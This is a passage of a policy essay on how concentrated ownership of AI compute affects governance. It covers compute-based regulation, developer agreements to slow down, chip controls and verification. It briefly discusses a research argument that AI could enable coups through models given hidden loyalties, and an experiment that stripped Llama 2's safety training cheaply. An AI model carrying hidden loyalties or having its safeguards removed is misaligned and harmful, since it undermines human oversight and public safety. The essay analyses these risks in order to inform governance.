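Rents would fall first. Neoclouds that borrowed to buy chips would then struggle to repay their lenders, and developers that promised to buy years of compute would struggle to pay their suppliers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could survive the losses because they have large profits from other businesses, and they could then buy chips, buildings and whole companies cheaply. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that big technology companies had for years paid for most AI infrastructure out of their own revenue,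 and had an interest in keeping their dominance in cloud computing.

The investor Ruchir Sharma makes a similar prediction in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Sharma thinks rising long-term interest rates could end the boom, partly because technology companies invest in AI firms that then buy their services. A shake-out among roughly 70,000 AI start-ups would follow, and a few survivors would come out stronger.

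The effect on the HHI depends on how much the largest owners bought. If the five hyperscalers bought half of everyone else's compute, in proportion to what they already own, the HHI among owners would rise from under 1,300 to about 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. If they bought all of it, the HHI would reach about 2,450. Buying all of it is unrealistic because Chinese companies' chips would not be for sale to them, but buying half would require only a severe bust and permissive regulators.

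The hyperscalers might not be able to buy. Their expansion was already straining their cash in 2026, and Oracle in particular depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay. Other buyers, including universities and new developers, could also pick up cheap chips, although hardware loses value quickly when each generation does much more computing per watt.

*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception, because they could remain available after the companies that paid for them fail and give later developers something to build on, provided that regulation supports such work. Those developers would still need chips to run the models, so how much they gained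 would depend on who had bought the failed companies' hardware and what they charged to rent it out.

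## Whether concentrated compute makes AI easier or harder to govern

A regulator can more easily find out who is building powerful AI, or stop someone from building it, if only a few companies have enough chips. But those companies may also become too powerful, or too useful, for the government to control.

### Why few owners could help

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Five of the 19 co-authors worked at OpenAI. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and conclude that compute is the easiest to govern, for four reasons:

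- Regulators can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, by an estimate they cite.
- Its holder can withhold it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect a user, and two users can't have the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
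- Officials can count it. Chips have rated speeds, while there is no good unit for talent.
- It comes from a narrow supply chain. TSMC, for example, depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A government could use these properties to see who is developing AI, to steer chips towards uses it favours, and to cut off developers that break the law. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules about the use of finished models can't replace this kind of control. One copy of a model runs on few chips, so officials could never find every copy, and a thief could run a stolen one almost anywhere. Training, by contrast, requires a large and visible cluster.

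Concentration gives regulators fewer firms to watch. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, together with CoreWeave and xAI, owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator with good records from those seven companies would know where most of the compute was, but not what the customers renting it were using it for.

### Agreements to slow down

Limits are also easier to agree on when there are few developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer had a 90% chance of joining an agreement and keeping to it, independently of the others. There would be a 59% chance that the five largest would all do so, but only a 2% chance that all 36 developers in Cen and colleagues' supply-chain dataset would.

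OpenAI proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026. Its leaders want developers to share limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. It had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

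The measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. Such a limit would miss much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from practice on tasks. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains at that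 stage.

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the day of OpenAI's proposal.

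The exchange gives some support to the argument about numbers, because two rivals published closely guarded data within two weeks. They are still far from an agreement. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say in its post where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers would also need to take part, and agreements between rivals to hold back a product can break competition law.

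OpenAI's metric assesses the model rather than the chips behind it. One reason to prefer this, given in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would miss. However, while outsiders can buy photographs of data centres, only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model.

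### Why few owners could do harm

A company that controls scarce compute helps decide what gets built. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the term "private governance" for contracts and technical choices that set important conditions for people who can't negotiate them. The risk is greatest when a service is important, its supplier is hard to replace, the supplier's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions reviewed. Marciniak doesn't regard size itself as a violation of rights. The article reviews other research and doesn't measure how often the four conditions occur together.

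They plausibly do for small users of AI chips during a shortage. A large tenant can enforce its contract in court, but a university or start-up has nothing to appeal against if a cloud company doesn't offer it any chips.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* raises a similar worry, saying competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Yet the agreement it proposes is feasible largely because so few developers are competing.

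Governments may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. An agency that runs its services on one supplier's AI can fine that supplier, but would hesitate to shut it down. In electricity, Marciniak points out that a few very large customers can shape a region's grid plans while remaining free to build elsewhere. Such dependence has not stopped Ireland from adopting a new policy for connecting data centres, or Ohio from introducing special tariffs that make data centres bear more of the risk of new infrastructure.

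This argument depends on where the compute is. The United States has about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 and is home to most of the largest owners, so it can inspect sites, demand records and restrict exports. In the database that Winer checked, the European Union's known AI sites have less total power than Colossus 2 alone. The EU can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there, and the Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage through ASML and TSMC. Most other countries would suffer if they lost access to American compute and have little to threaten in return. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, but it would leave those countries with little say.

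### What outside researchers can check

Marciniak argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be free to study frontier models but unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about them. A university running 100 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 377 years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training.

However, many checks don't require retraining the model. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The altered model then complied with most harmful requests. The researchers could do this because Meta had published the model's parameters. For tests of a finished model, lack of access is often a bigger obstacle than lack of chips. But checking claims about how a training method works at large scale does take large experiments.

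Companies sometimes give universities free cloud credits. The credits help, but Marciniak warns that they can steer research towards topics that suit the supplier's platform. They can also leave researchers dependent on the firms they are supposed to evaluate.

### Could control of AI help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Their argument can be laid out in five premises:

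1. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse.
2. AI systems that outperform people at most tasks could replace them, so whoever controls the systems would need few supporters.
3. A leader could make the systems loyal to one person. A head of state might do this openly while replacing staff with AI. The head of an AI company might do it secretly, by building a hidden loyalty into models that the armed forces later use.
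4. A few people could be the only ones with access to the best systems, which might far surpass everyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.
5. Courts, legislatures, employees and rivals might not notice or respond in time.

History supports the premise about refusal. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. The premise that AI could replace those troops is a forecast. AI is already very strong at some of the relevant skills. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Landymore mentions a spate of hacks in which attackers used or may have used AI. But replacing an army or a ministry would also take robots, weapons and legal authority, which AI developers don't have. Whether a model has hidden loyalties depends on how the company trains it, which can't be determined by counting the company's chips.

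Compute matters most to the premise about exclusive access. At the end of 2025, none of the five largest developers had far more compute than all the others. Davidson and co-authors worry that a gap could open quickly if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead would speed up the leader's research and widen the lead. Experiments need chips, so a rival with as much compute as the leader would have some chance of catching up, while one with a tenth as much might not.

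The argument applies to governments as well as companies, since a head of state already commands an army. This complicates regulating AI through hardware, because an official who can switch off any large cluster to stop a reckless company could also use that power against political opponents. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that central control of compute could help powerful companies capture the regulator or help a government suppress dissent. They saw no sign in 2024 that compute providers were using their existing power for political ends.

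### Does compute determine capability?

Both arguments assume that companies with more compute can build more capable AI. If they couldn't, a regulator would learn little from tracking chips, and a company wouldn't gain much power by owning them.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that AI laws largely rely on a narrower assumption, that capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In January 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach "may be hitting a wall". The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that it wasn't, since both fall over time. But Caputo was right that developers were also turning to other methods, such as having models do more calculation before they answer.

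Those methods seem to have worked. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. Such reasoning models appeared and developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, though the timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration.

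Reasoning and reinforcement learning also use chips, so a company's total compute still matters. The shift to these methods is a bigger problem for laws that count only training operations, because they leave out the compute a model uses while answering. This strengthens the case for monitoring companies' holdings as well as training runs.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for regulation through compute. If developers become *g* times more efficient each year, then:

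operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

If *g* = 3 (an illustrative figure), then three years from now it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ to train today. That is well below the EU's threshold, and a company with only 1,000 H100s could train such a model in about 54 days at 40% utilisation.

Sastry and colleagues answer that although reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year, building the best model takes more, so a few large companies will probably keep building the best ones. That is reassuring about only some dangers. A coup of the kind Davidson and co-authors describe would need better AI than anyone else has, and a regulator could look for that among the largest holders of compute. But designing a dangerous pathogen takes a fixed level of skill, which comes within reach of more companies each year.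 Some risky models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

The largest developers' lead could still give society time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful models to build defences before similar abilities spread to hardware that nobody can supervise. That time may be short, since the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026.

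### Can owners cut users off, and will they stay few?

An owner of AI compute can physically disconnect a tenant, which is firmer control than anyone has over data or algorithms. Using that control can be expensive, as it would be for SpaceX if it cut off Anthropic. It can also be legally complicated. With Anthropic's leased TPUs, for example, it isn't obvious whether a government should order the chips' legal owner, the building's operator or Anthropic to stop.

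Supervision by cloud companies also misses developers that use their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, accounted for only about 48% of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. Most of the other three developers' compute belonged to their parent companies, so a regulator would have had to inspect it directly.

Controls on sales leak as well, though the chips smuggled into China probably amount to only about 3% of the world total.

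Ownership of AI computing power has stayed concentrated so far, but the rapid growth of Nvidia's smaller customers could spread it out while its use becomes more concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments would then find it harder to supervise AI through cloud companies, because there would be more of them to deal with, but the two developers' power would give governments more reason to supervise them.

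The supply chain is the most concentrated point, but governments may weaken their control over it when they use it to restrict access. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to a country gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Huawei's growth since then fits that warning. The company might have expanded anyway, but export controls gave it customers who had few other choices.

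### Comparing the remedies

Public compute would help researchers most directly. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites two existing programmes, the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which pool publicly funded computers for many users. A cluster a tenth the size of Colossus 1 would have 27,600 H100e and, based on Colossus 1's estimated cost, would cost about $1.3 billion. It would support a great deal of work on smaller models, but repeating GPT-6 Astra's training would take the whole cluster about 16 months.

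Sharing a cluster also takes rules, because chip-hours that one project uses are lost to the others. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems and found that the shared systems that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitoring and a way for users to change the rules. Public compute would not reduce dependence on chip makers, since the money would go to the same designers and factories.

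Giving outside evaluators access to an AI company's systems takes fewer chips than giving them their own cluster, but it requires more trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would do more for outside scrutiny than giving the evaluators a cluster. However, the plan is voluntary, so the company could withdraw the access. A law could make access compulsory, but it would also increase the number of people who might leak a model's parameters.

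Davidson and co-authors want to widen access further, so that several independent groups can use the most capable systems and no one has them exclusively. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Wider access reduces the risk of a coup but makes it easier for someone to misuse a dangerous model.

Oversight through cloud providers can use information they already have, such as how many chip-hours a customer buys, on which chips, and how those chips are connected. Sastry and colleagues suggest identity checks for very large customers, and conditions such as submitting audit results before a large deployment. Because providers profit from approving customers' requests, the government would set the conditions and the providers would only enforce them.

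The burden on ordinary customers stays small only if the threshold stays high. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ operations of cloud compute cost at least $100 million, far beyond the budget of any university laboratory or start-up. The same compute costs about $60 million at 40% utilisation and the roughly $1.70 per H100-hour that OpenAI paid in 2025. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. Raising a threshold spares smaller companies, but it also exempts models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier.

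Reporting duties are the least burdensome remedy and don't directly constrain anyone. Company totals would help in deciding whom to inspect, since they would show who could train a leading model, though not who was doing so. Anthropic proposes that developers also publish how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents, and it has released its own first figures. If other developers did the same in a common format, outsiders could compare research compute without relying on leaks and company accounts.

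The most forceful remedy would build controls into the chips. A chip might work only with a digital licence that a regulator renews, or it might limit the speed of its connections to chips outside a fixed group, which would prevent large clusters. Hackers would try to break these controls and governments might abuse them, so Sastry and colleagues would consider a remote off switch only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high.

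The mechanism would also not cover chips already in use. If every chip sold from January 2027 had it and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips with the mechanism would make up about 84% of the world's compute by the end of 2028. The other 16% would still be more than 50 million H100e, about 190 times Colossus 1.

### How accurate the figures need to be

Some of these remedies work with rough numbers, and others would fail with anything less than an inspector's count.

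| Purpose | What officials need to know | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the industry | Rough shares of the largest owners and users | A factor of 1.4 is enough |
| Planning public compute | Size and cost of the leading clusters | A factor of 2 may be enough |
| Choosing which companies must report | Whether a company is anywhere near the threshold | A factor of 1.4, if officials also ask companies somewhat below it |
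| Enforcing a limit on holdings | Every significant cluster and who controls it | Within a few per cent, with almost nothing missing |
| Enforcing a limit on training | What the chips actually calculated | Holdings figures can't answer this |

About four in five of Epoch AI's site estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Errors of that size would still leave the five hyperscalers with most of the world's compute. If the estimate of their holdings, 14.2 million H100e, were 1.4 times too high and the estimate for everyone else were 1.4 times too low, the hyperscalers would own about 56%.

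Enforcing a treaty would require much more accurate estimates. Suppose each party may have 1 million H100e, and inspectors have only an estimate of the same quality. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a party exactly at the limit would receive an estimate above 1.84 million one time in a hundred. If inspectors accept that rate of false accusations, they can act only on estimates above 1.84 million. A party that secretly had 1.84 million would avoid action half the time. For a developer that quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2025, the extra 84% equals about five months of growth. To cut the margin to 10%, inspectors would need a typical error of about 4%.

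Adding up estimates for several sites reduces the relative error because some of the individual errors cancel out. With ten equal sites and independent errors, inspectors could act on estimates about 20% above the limit. But errors are not independent when they come from the same cooling model or the same guess about which chips a company bought. The total also leaves out sites that nobody has found, and the best public survey covers only about half of the world's compute.

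Limits on training are even harder to check from outside. With 1.7 million H100e, roughly OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a developer could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about eight days if it used every chip at 40% utilisation. Even a perfect count of its chips would not reveal whether it had done so. Inspectors would need records of what the chips ran, which contain trade secrets and sometimes customers' data.

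Sastry and colleagues describe a possible way around this. A chip could keep protected records of its work and give the regulator only a yes-or-no answer about whether a calculation followed the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead without exposing its design. In 2024, the method still needed a good deal of research for AI chips, including on how to stop an owner from tampering with the records.
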